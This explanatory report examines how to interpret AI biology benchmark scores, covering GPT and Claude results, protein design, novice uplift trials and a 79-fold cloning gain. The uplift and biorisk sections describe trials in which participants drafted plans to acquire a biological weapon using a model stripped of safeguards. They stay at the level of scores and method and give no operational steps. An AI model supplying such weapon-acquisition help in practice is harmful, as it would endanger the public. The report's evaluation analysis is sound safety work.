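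OpenAI tested eleven GPT models and none from competitors. At extra-high reasoning effort, the highest setting that all eleven share, GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the credit, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0%, GPT-6.1 Terra 75.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned 84.5%. GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% for structures but only about half the credit for selecting compounds and for predicting numerical properties.

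If the four components counted equally, GPT-6 Astra could have scored at most about 74% overall, even with perfect explanations: (95.4 + 100 + 50 + 50) ÷ 4 ≈ 74. Assuming that the overall score is a weighted average of the components, selection and prediction together make up no more than about a third of the weight. Structures and explanations make up the rest, and OpenAI says the model is strongest in those two.

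The same reasoning helps to identify the source of the 25-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's written summary gives component scores only for GPT-6 Astra, so a reader can only set limits on how much each component contributed. Selection and prediction make up a third of the score, and Astra earned half the credit on them. Even if Sol had earned nothing on them, they would explain only about 17 points of the gain, and at least eight would have to come from structures and explanations. If Sol had earned 40% on selection and prediction, which seems more likely, they would explain only about three points.

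Reconstructing structures is probably the main reason for the difference in scores. In one problem, the models had to join three parts of a molecule while keeping a ring of 18 atoms intact. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts and Sol failed in all ten. In the answer OpenAI shows, Sol produced a ring of 15 atoms. One problem can't show how much each skill contributed, but a difference this large on a basic task suggests that Sol lost a lot of credit for misreading molecules.

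OpenAI argues that this improvement is valuable because a chemist can't rely on conclusions about a molecule the model has misidentified. But its value depends on the user. A laboratory that already stores its molecules in machine-readable form may have little need for a model that reads drawings, and would care more about the components on which GPT-6 Astra still earns about half the credit. The overall multiple of 1.4 doesn't show how much the model has improved on those components.

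OpenAI cautions that the results "do not establish whether models can discover new drugs or improve laboratory decisions." The models may have seen the published sources during training, and each answer was a single attempt without tools, feedback or new experiments.

Scores reported under the name MedChemBench also changed during 2026. In June, OpenAI described a version that included retrosynthesis (working out how to make a molecule from simpler ones), on which GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%. In July, GPT-5.5 scored 35.5% on a version that OpenAI labelled internal. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September, the software company Vellum reported internal scores of 49.3% for Astra and 47.4% for Sol, a multiple of 1.04. Vellum's figure for Sol is slightly lower than the 48.3% that OpenAI published in July, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers. Still, a lead of about two points in September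 had grown to 25 points by November. If both reports are accurate, the tasks, weights or test settings must have changed a lot.

### The case for a single score

A combined score is less noisy than its components. With one attempt per task, a pass rate of 36% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points on 750 tasks. On a seventh of those tasks the margin is about nine points, and on nine tasks it is about 31 points.

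Looking at many components also makes it easy to find a gain that is due to chance. If someone compares two equally good models on seven independent workflows, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, there is a 30% chance that at least one workflow will show a "significant" difference. A developer can put that workflow in a headline. An overall score chosen in advance prevents this and makes it easier to follow progress from one model to the next.

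The score has to use the same tasks, weights and marking over time, and its makers should settle these before they see the results. The weights should roughly match the work the reader cares about. They matter less when the components tend to rise together. If every component doubles, for example, the overall score doubles whatever the weights. MedChemBench's overall score is fine for following one developer's models on a fixed version of the test, but it is a poor guide to how well those models choose compounds, because GPT-6 Astra's component scores are so uneven.

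### Reweighting the score

To find out what a domain score means for a particular use, readers can start with the component table, including the number of tasks in each component. If the developer gives only a few component scores, readers may still be able to work out limits, as with MedChemBench.

The next step is to find the component whose score changed most and check how much it contributed to the overall gain. Its contribution is the change in its score multiplied by its weight, so a large change in a nine-task component with little weight may contribute almost nothing. The component should also have enough tasks to rule out luck as the explanation for the change.

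A reader can then replace the benchmark's weights with the shares of each kind of task in the intended work. If 90% of a laboratory's questions come with files or links, the pass rates from LifeSciBench imply that GPT-Rosalind would score about 29.8% and GPT-5.5 about 22.7%, a multiple of 1.31 instead of 1.40. GPT-Rosalind has the higher pass rate both with and without files or links, so it would lead for any mix of the two, by a multiple between 1.28 and 1.51.

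Overall rankings are less reliable when each model leads on some tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of the five models on 214 LifeSciBench tasks, even though its average credit was six points below GPT-Rosalind's. Some of these wins were probably luck, but Liu and colleagues found that they were more common on some difficult tasks that required exact outputs, such as DNA sequences. The overall winner may therefore not be the best choice for a laboratory that mostly needs such outputs.

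It helps to calculate the point at which the ranking changes. If Model A scores 90% on literature and 20% on design, and Model B scores 70% and 35%, A leads by 55% to 52.5% when literature and design count equally. B moves ahead once design makes up more than 57% of the work, and at 80% it leads by 42% to 34%. A laboratory that expects between half and two-thirds of its work to be design can't tell from these scores which model would suit it better, and would do better to try both on a sample of its own tasks.

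## Deciding whether the gain is specific to biology

A model's biology score can rise without the model getting better at biology. GeneBench-Pro requires programming and statistics as well as genetics, BixBench3 requires a model to keep a long analysis on track, and many LifeSciBench tasks require it to read files. A model that improves at these general skills will do better on all three tests, and probably on similar tests about economics or climate.

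A *specialised gain* is the part of a model's improvement in biology that its general improvement wouldn't predict. It matters most to someone choosing between a biology model and a general one. If the gain is general, a laboratory can get it from any strong model, and the next general model may well overtake the specialised one.

### Predicting the biology score

The relationship between earlier models' biology scores and their scores in other fields can be used to predict a new model's biology score. The difference between its actual score and this prediction is an estimate of the specialised gain. The table shows the calculation with invented results. The general score is an average over tests in mathematics, law, programming and other subjects outside biology.

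| Model | General score | Biology score | Predicted biology score | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 30 | 14 | 15 | −1 |
| Old model B | 40 | 22 | 20 | +2 |
| Old model C | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Old model D | 60 | 28 | 30 | −2 |
| Old model E | 70 | 36 | 35 | +1 |
| New model F | 80 | 42 | 40 | +2 |
| New model G | 60 | 40 | 30 | +10 |

In the line that best fits the five old models, the biology score is half the general score. F scores 1.7 times as high as C in biology, and G scores 1.6 times as high. F gains 17 points over C, but its general score predicts 15 of them. G gains 15 points over C, and its general score predicts only 5. That leaves a gain specific to biology of 10 points for G and 2 for F, although F has the larger multiple.

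A line fitted to only five old models gives an uncertain prediction. The 95% range extends about seven points either way for G and about eight for F, whose general score lies beyond those of the old models. G's ten-point gain over its prediction falls outside this range, but a five-point gain would not have. A straight line also fits badly when scores are near 0% or 100%, where it is better to use the logarithm of the odds.

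The result depends on which tests make up the general score. If the biology test is data analysis in Python and the general score comes from written exams, a model that has improved at coding will show a large remainder that has nothing to do with biology. Data analysis tests in other fields, with the same harness and time limit, would be a fairer predictor. A closer check would be to give both models the same statistical problem twice, once about genes and once with the genes relabelled as shops. If the new model's lead is just as large with shops, the lead comes from skill at statistics.

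Not every remainder reflects skill. Contamination of the biology test can produce a positive one, and refusals can produce a negative one.

### How closely scores move together

Prediction works only if scores in different fields tend to rise together. Across several years of models, they generally do, which is why the Epoch Capabilities Index can describe each model with a single ability score. But a strong correlation across a wide range of models doesn't help much in comparing two similar ones.

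Suppose general and biology scores have a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean either score predicts the other exactly, and biology scores have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 15 percentage points. Predictions of biology scores from general scores will typically miss by about 4.7 points (15 × √(1 − 0.95²)). If the general scores of the leading models are only a fifth as spread out, the misses will be just as large, and the correlation among those models will fall to about 0.5. If one of these models leads another by three or four points in biology, the difference could easily be ordinary scatter.

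A new model can score higher on some biology tests and lower on others. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship, with GPT-6 Astra on several sets of difficult questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher on the Virology Capabilities Test and on an updated version that is harder to pass by using shortcuts. It also scored slightly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio excluded questions that a model refused to answer, so the two lower scores don't simply reflect more refusals.

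### GPT-Rosalind and general models

If any model shows a gain specific to biology, GPT-Rosalind should, because OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (April 16, 2026), describes it as "purpose-built" for scientific research and drug discovery.

GPT-Rosalind's lead at launch was small. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that it scored 0.751 on BixBench, the test built from published bioinformatics analyses. That was 1.03 times GPT-5.4's score of 0.732. OpenAI's general models had recently made larger gains on the same test. The article's chart caption lists GPT-5 at 0.611 and GPT-5.2 at 0.698, although the article's text gives a different figure for GPT-5.

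GPT-Rosalind also scored higher than GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 kinds of task in LABBench2, FutureHouse's test of research skills. This is weak evidence, because when two models are compared on 11 tasks without ties, one of them always scores higher on at least six. The size of the differences is more informative. The largest was on CloningQA, where the model has to design all the DNA and enzymes for a cloning protocol. Designing these is clearly a biological skill, but the largest of 11 differences is likely to be partly due to luck.

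In June, OpenAI updated the model to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it described as combining GPT-5.5's coding and tool use with stronger ability in fields such as medicinal chemistry. Comparing this version with the April one would therefore measure general and specialised gains together.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) provides a better comparison because its baseline is GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI trained on additional life-sciences data to make GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI says the two are comparable outside biology, though it publishes no scores to show this. If that is right, general improvement would not explain any difference between them in biology. The card covers both useful research tasks and tests of misuse risk.

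| Skill tested | Purpose | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | Usefulness | 25.1% | 27.5% | +2.4 |
| Genomic data analysis | Usefulness | 20.4% | 21.6% | +1.2 |
| Applied research (LifeSciBench) | Usefulness | 58.8% | 63.4% | +4.6 |
| Laboratory protocols (LabWorkBench) | Usefulness | 55.8% | 63.2% | +7.4 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Risk | 37.3% | 36.4% | −0.9 |
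| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Risk | 44.1% | 53.3% | +9.2 |
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological risk | Risk | 78.3% | 81.1% | +2.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Risk | 53.7% | 51.2% | −2.5 |
| Recognising proteins that bind a target | Risk | 0.4% | 3.1% | +2.7 |
| DNA sequence design | Risk | 13.8% | 13.6% | −0.2 |

The specialised model scores 1.06 to 1.13 times as high as GPT-5.5 on the four useful tasks. On the risk tests it scores about two points higher on average, mostly because of one test. OpenAI writes that the model meets or exceeds GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology, but the card's tables also show it slightly behind on published protocols and DNA design. Neither difference means much, since the larger one, 0.9 points on 108 questions, is about one question.

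Usefulness and risk scores are therefore only loosely related, and the skill a test measures seems to matter more than the test's purpose. The largest gain in each group is on a test about what happens when someone changes a laboratory protocol or makes a mistake in it. The model's largest decline is in virology, which OpenAI did not specifically train it on. The model appears to have improved specifically at practical laboratory work, although it made no such gain on published protocols. The card gives no margins of error, so some of the pattern may be chance.

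The largest multiple in the table is almost eight, for recognising proteins that bind a target, but both models were very bad at this. Only one of the five candidates in each problem bound, so a random guess would be right a fifth of the time. Both models did much worse than that, even though the scoring apparently allowed four attempts. This may be because OpenAI didn't tell them that only one candidate bound. GPT-5.5 Pro, with roughly ten times the computing budget, scored zero.

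OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. If GPT-5.5 refused some of the test questions, part of the specialised model's lead comes from refusing fewer of them. The card gives no refusal rates for either model.

A laboratory testing the two models itself should also give them the same tools. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's free plugin, which connects models to more than 50 public databases and biology tools, also works with the company's standard models.

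### GPT-Rosalind-6

The next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, was released on October 30. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI added no training data and did no further tuning. The two products differ in which questions they answer and who may use them.

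GPT-Rosalind-6 still did far better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in OpenAI's own tests.

| Useful research tasks | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 28.9% | 49.6% | 1.7 |
| Genomic data analysis | 16.7% | 37.7% | 2.3 |
| Tasks from practising scientists | 44.0% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

Replacing the underlying general model raised the score of OpenAI's biology model by 17 to 21 points on each test of genomic data analysis, so OpenAI could accurately say that the model had become more than twice as good at this work. In June, specialised training had added one to five points on the same kinds of task.

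The gain may still be partly specific to biology. A general-purpose model can still be trained heavily in one field, and Astra's training may have included much more biology than GPT-5.5's. To find out, one would have to predict Astra's biology scores from its scores in other fields and compare the predictions with its actual scores.

The June and October results also can't be compared directly. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) groups useful tasks under the same three headings as the June card, but the same model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, scored 63.4% on applied research in June and 44.0% in October.

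GPT-Rosalind-6 shouldn't be any more capable than Astra, and its scores on useful tasks fit this. Its results in genomics and medicinal chemistry are within a point of those OpenAI and Vellum reported for Astra in September, assuming the tests were the same.

Refusals seem to explain the whole gap between GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra on questions about biological risk. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%, based on each model's most common answer in 32 attempts. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Without the refused questions, Astra's accuracy is about 89% and GPT-Rosalind-6's about 86%. This calculation is rough because OpenAI may not have counted refusals over the same 32 attempts.

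Two models with the same underlying ability can therefore score about the same on usefulness but differently on risk. GPT-Rosalind-6 does about as well as Astra on research tasks but scores 15 points higher on the risk questions because it answers more of them. The difference is not a specialised gain in hazardous knowledge, although GPT-Rosalind-6 does give its users more information.

### General models doing specialised work

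Biologists usually design proteins with specialised models that generate three-dimensional structures and the amino acid chains that form them. On November 24, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which gives evidence that a general model can do much of this work using only reasoning and ordinary code. Researchers could specify where a small protein should attach to its target and how many coils or strands it should have, and an internal model followed the instructions about shape almost perfectly.

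In computational tests, the latest GPT-6 models matched or beat specialised models on most of 14 tasks. But they failed to predict the structure of a whole protein, scoring 0.38 for similarity to the real structure, while a specialised model scored 0.93. A laboratory that needs accurate structures should still use its specialised tools. Some of the best results came from an internal research model, so they may not apply to the models OpenAI sells.

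In an account of GPT-4b micro, an earlier model that it trained specially on proteins, OpenAI wrote that computational tests are "often of limited value" because it is unclear whether better scores make a model more useful in practice.

OpenAI also worked with a partner, Onava, on laboratory tests of designs made with GPT-6. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11%) bound their targets, and there was evidence of binding for all five targets. But specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates for these experiments. The laboratory results therefore show what GPT-6 and specialised models can do together, while the claim that GPT-6 can work without them rests on the computational tests. To measure GPT-6's contribution to the laboratory results, researchers would have to run the specialised models alone on the same targets and test the same number of designs.

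### Why hit rates don't form a clean multiple

Anthropic published a similar experiment in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and a preview of Mythos designed binders, small proteins that attach to a target, for 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Between 22% and 35% of them bound, depending on the setup. Anthropic puts the norm in the field at 10% to 15%, so the models' success rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.5 times the norm.

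In total, 354 of the 1,320 designs from Anthropic's models bound, or 27%. This is 2.5 times OpenAI's hit rate, but the two companies used different targets, and some targets are much harder to bind than others, so it doesn't mean Claude is 2.5 times as good as GPT-6 at designing proteins. Anthropic's models had a 40% hit rate on RBX1, but none of their 90 designs for maltose-binding protein bound.

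Suppose two teams are equally skilled. For both, 40% of designs bind an easy target and 2% bind a hard one. The first team tests 80 designs on the easy target and 20 on the hard one, and gets a hit rate of about 32%. The second tests 20 on the easy target and 80 on the hard one, and gets about 10%. The first team looks more than three times as good, entirely because of how it divided its designs between the targets.

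Comparing results on one target solves only this problem. On RBX1, the Mythos preview's hit rate was 40%, almost 11 times the 3.7% that human entrants averaged in a competition. The human average includes weaker entrants, and a team can also raise its hit rate by generating more candidates and discarding more of them before testing. Claude's best design beat the winning entry, which is better evidence of how it compares with the strongest human competitor, but this is one design against one target.

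Claude also relied on existing open-source models to produce and assess the designs. It chose where on each target the designs should bind, ran the models, and decided which designs to test. In one setup it could use up to 12,500 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips over two days. Much of its success may therefore reflect skill at managing software, which would also help it in other fields. A fair test of its contribution would give a specialist or a standard program the same design models and computing time.

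General ability doesn't reliably predict success on a particular target. The Mythos preview was stronger overall, but it failed on TNFα, a protein that anti-inflammatory drugs block, while Opus 4.8 succeeded. The Next Web reports that Anthropic didn't know why.

### Small models trained on one kind of data

Specialised models can still be better when the task depends on patterns in a particular kind of measurement. LongevityBench, developed by the drug company Insilico Medicine, has 17 tasks about ageing that use clinical and molecular data. In one task, the model compares people's biological ages using chemical marks on their DNA. In another, it predicts a person's age from protein measurements.

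Researchers tested general models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five small models that Insilico trained for research on ageing. Arab News reports that the small models matched or beat most of the general ones. One beat every general model on the DNA task. Another, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a much lower average error on the protein task than the best general model.

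This looks like a large specialised gain, since nobody would expect such small models to do better than the leading ones in most fields. It may also be narrow, because Insilico made both the test and the specialised models, and probably trained the models on measurements much like those in the tasks. The models' success is useful to someone who wants to estimate age from such data, but it is little evidence that they could plan an experiment or review a paper.

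The protein results fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-6 did best where it could work out a design with reasoning and code, and worst at predicting whole structures, which specialised models learn to do from large collections of known structures. This pattern may not last, because a developer can train a general model on the same data.

Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told Arab News that the general models could also perform differently on the same biological information depending on whether they had to compare two samples, estimate a number or choose a category. Researchers checking whether a gain is specific to biology should therefore use the same question format for biology and for other fields. If the biology test consists of comparisons and the other tests require numerical estimates, a model that has only become better at comparisons will seem to have become better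 at biology.

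## Checking results with people and in the laboratory

A model's test score doesn't show what happens when somebody uses the model. A scientist may fail to recognise a good answer, or may already know it. To measure the effect on people, researchers can run an uplift study, in which some participants work with a model and others without one.

### How an uplift study works

The largest laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, with safety training but no technical instruction.

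An independent statistician randomly assigned each person to work with or without language models. If participants had chosen their own group, the most motivated or technically confident might have picked the models, and their success would have made the models look more useful than they were.

The control group could use the internet, including YouTube and scientific databases. The team blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, along with email and messaging, so that nobody could get help from outside. Anthropic, which has run its own trials, says the reason to use the internet as the comparison is that it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model.

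The trial's cell-culture task shows why a control group matters. Participants had to keep human cells alive and growing through three rounds of transfer to fresh containers. Of those with models, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group. Without the control group, the 69% would look like proof that a chatbot can teach a beginner to grow cells. The success rate with models was only 1.25 times as high, and chance may have made the measured gain larger or smaller than the true one.

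Researchers should also choose the main outcome in advance. Hong and colleagues recorded success on five tasks, partial progress, speed and the number of attempts. With so many measures, one could easily favour the models by chance. They therefore registered a single main outcome before the trial began: completing cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had supplied too little DNA for the original mark to be reasonable. They didn't yet know who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour the models.

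A study like this compares people who use a model with people who don't. To show that a new model is several times better than an old one, researchers would need a third group using the old model. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without a model, 20% with the old one and 30% with the new one. The success rate with the new model is three times the rate without a model, but only 1.5 times the rate with the old one.

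### Two studies with opposite headlines

Zhang and colleagues found that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models, but tested them only on computer-based work. Ten participants from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, including graduates in English, film and sociology, did the written tests. They alternated between working with and without models, so the comparison doesn't depend on two groups being equally able. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and knew some Python, did the longer coding tasks, typically one each.

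| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 for written tests, 47 for coding tasks | 153, mostly undergraduates |
| Assignment | Alternating for written tests, one condition per person for coding tasks | Random |
| Models | Several from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | The same generation, plus GPT-5 in the last weeks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | Up to 39 sessions of four hours |
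| Main outcome | Accuracy | Completing three laboratory tasks |
| Success without models | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Success with models | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| Ratio of success rates | About 3.4 | 0.79 |

The gains in the study by Zhang and colleagues were large on most tests. People scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 10.4% without and 41.3% with them on a test about human pathogens. The only exception was a long virology exercise, on which people scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Everyone received the scientific paper behind that exercise, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that people therefore didn't need to search for information, which models might have helped them do. That is plausible, but a mistake in the instructions makes the result harder to interpret.

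The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the comparison is weak evidence of who would do better with equal time.

Four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without them completed the main sequence in the laboratory. The counts below are consistent with the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

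| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 of 77 | 59 of 76 | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 14 of 77 | 9 of 76 | 1.54 |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 8 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 1.58 |
| Cell culture, cloning and virus production | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.79 |

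None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, and its difference is significant when the analysis includes only the 128 people who attended nearly every session. That analysis is weaker evidence because leaving out people who dropped out or missed sessions can make two randomly assigned groups less alike.

### Why the results differ

Both studies used models from about the same time, so newer models can't explain the larger gain on the computer-based tasks. The kind of task probably matters most. On a written test, participants can submit the model's answer, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 80% of the participants with models asked for direct answers to key questions. In a laboratory, participants still have to carry out the model's instructions, even when those are correct.

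Even on written tests, people using a model can score much lower than the model does alone. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a score of 43.8% for the leading model in the original study of the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices who could use several strong models scored 27.7%. They answered only some of the questions, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on most of their tests.

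The laboratory participants' experiences also suggest that written advice has limits. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. In the cloning task, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but they requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

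Some participants may have used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of training with them, but 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Asking better questions might have helped more than asking more of them, but the trial didn't test this.

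With so few finishers, chance could have had a large effect on the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with models to finish. Only five people in the control group finished, so at least 13 people with models would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

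Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. The ratios of 3.4 and 0.79 measure different things, and both could be right.

### What the laboratory trial rules out

The 95% interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. This range is too wide to support the conclusion that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory.

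To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence). They put the chance of a positive effect at about 86%. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

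The records of partial progress support the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with models than without. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. These participants seem to have got further, even though they were no more likely to finish the whole sequence.

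The trial showed that access to a mid-2025 model wasn't enough to make most novices competent at this work within eight weeks, since 73 of 77 didn't finish. The results also make an average gain of more than about 2.6 times per task unlikely for similar users. A doubling is still possible, and the trial can't show what newer models or better-trained users would achieve.

The conditions were easier than real life in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory with the materials in stock and the tasks were separate exercises that didn't have to fit together into one project. But they were also harder, because participants couldn't ask a knowledgeable friend or study outside the sessions. According to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, such assessments understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume.

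### Anthropic's planning trial

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a smaller study that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric. Because participants only wrote plans, the study did not measure their ability to carry them out.

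The participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. *Claude 4*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's results, gives the scores as 63% and 25%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. Anthropic had treated a multiple of five or more as a sign of significant additional risk. According to the same summary, the highest multiple Anthropic considered acceptable was 2.8.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it chose its level of concern, which was five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, which strengthens the objection, because reaching that level would have required a score of 125%. Unless scores could exceed 100%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the control group's. Anthropic may have chosen the level before it knew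 the control group's score, but the level can't serve as a warning if no result can reach it.

The groups were also too small to give a precise multiple. If the 13 points are 95% margins of error, the multiple could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4, a range that extends well below and well above 2.8. Anthropic didn't take the result as proof of safety, and released Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution.

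### Newer models and trained scientists

Anthropic has since run a virology planning trial with newer models. According to *RSP Evaluations*, another secondary summary, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. A claim about a new model needs this kind of comparison, in which both groups use a model. The newer model led to about a third fewer critical failures, but a plan with four of them would presumably still not work.

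The summary also gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview". The ratio is about 2.5, as in the 2025 trial, but the higher score may come from the model working alone, in which case the ratio doesn't measure uplift.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' using 2026 models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that uplift studies are slow, expensive and ethically constrained. By the time a trial has recruited participants, run for two months and reported its results, developers have usually released stronger models. Readers therefore often have to choose between recent test scores and older evidence about people.

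There is even less evidence about trained scientists. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Measuring how much the system helped would require a similar group to attempt the same experiments without it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous biology experience changed the models' effect on cell culture, but all their participants were close to beginners, so this result hardly tests the suggestion.

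A success rate may also be the wrong outcome to measure for specialists. If they already succeed 80% of the time, no model can raise their success rate by more than a factor of 1.25. A model might still halve the time they spend, but only a study that recorded their time would detect this.

### The 79-fold cloning gain

OpenAI reported the 79-fold cloning gain in December 2025, from work with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. The work started from Gibson assembly, a standard method in which enzymes join pieces of DNA that have matching ends. Bacteria then take up the joined DNA and copy it. GPT-5 proposed changes to both stages.

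The figure of 79 is the overall gain in verified clones, which are bacterial colonies carrying the correct DNA. The gains from joining the DNA and from getting it into bacteria multiply, so neither stage had to become 79 times as good. For example, a threefold gain in the first and a 26-fold gain in the second would give a 78-fold gain overall.

The extra clones are little use to a laboratory that already has enough, but they could matter a great deal to one that wants to test a huge collection of gene variants, because each clone usually carries only one variant.

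Even there, the benefit is less than 79-fold. Suppose a collection contains a million equally common variants and the old protocol yields 100,000 clones. Because some variants will turn up more than once, the clones will include about 9.5% of the collection (1 − e^(−0.1)). With 79 times as many clones, the laboratory would capture nearly all the variants, about 10.5 times as many as before.

A protocol tuned to one cloning reaction may improve results less with longer pieces of DNA, with other bacteria or in a laboratory whose starting protocol already works better. The best check would be for other laboratories to run the old and new protocols side by side on their own DNA.

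A better protocol wouldn't necessarily have helped the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial either. Many of them struggled to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and a more efficient reaction wouldn't have corrected a wrong choice.

### A chain of steps

A large gain on written tasks can have little effect in the laboratory. Suppose, for example, a project has nine steps that a model can help with in writing, such as finding a method or choosing reagents, and one step at the bench. The older model gets each written step right 70% of the time and the newer one 90%. The user succeeds at the bench step 5% of the time with either model.

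| | Older model | Newer model | Multiple | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One written step | 70% | 90% | 1.3 | 20 points |
| All nine written steps | 4.0% | 38.7% | 9.6 | 34.7 points |
| All nine written steps and the bench step | 0.20% | 1.94% | 9.6 | 1.7 points |

The bench step reduces both models' success rates by the same factor, so the newer model's rate is still 9.6 times the older model's. But out of 1,000 projects, the newer model would lead to only about 19 successes, compared with two for the older one. Someone with the older model could do slightly better than the newer model's result by raising the success rate at the bench from 5% to 50%, which would bring the overall success rate to 2.0%. If the bench rate stayed at 5%, even a model that never made a mistake in writing could raise the overall rate only to 5%.

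This calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. But a careful person may do well at all of them. In the extreme case, anyone who succeeds at the bench would also have succeeded at every written step, even with the older model. The total would then be 5% with either model, so the multiple would be 1.

Hong and colleagues' results show that it can be a poor assumption to treat success on different tasks as independent. Multiplying the control group's success rates for cell culture, cloning and virus production (55%, 18% and 12%) predicts that about one of its 76 members would complete all three, but five did. This is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Some people were probably also better at laboratory work in general.

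The calculation also assumes only one attempt in the laboratory. With 20 independent attempts at 5% each, the chance of succeeding at least once is 64%. The totals would then be 2.6% with the older model and 24.9% with the newer one, a difference of 22 points. But attempts are rarely independent, because somebody who fails through poor technique will often repeat the mistake. Materials and time also run out. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts at each task during the eight weeks, and most participants still failed at cloning and virus production.

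## Judging what a score says about misuse risk

High biology scores worry people because a model that can advise a virologist might also advise somebody who wants to make a biological weapon. But a score implies that danger only if four things are true: the test reflects a real skill, would-be attackers lack that skill, the model supplies it despite its safeguards, and having it changes what the attackers achieve. A benchmark result is direct evidence only of the model's skill.

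### What each claim needs

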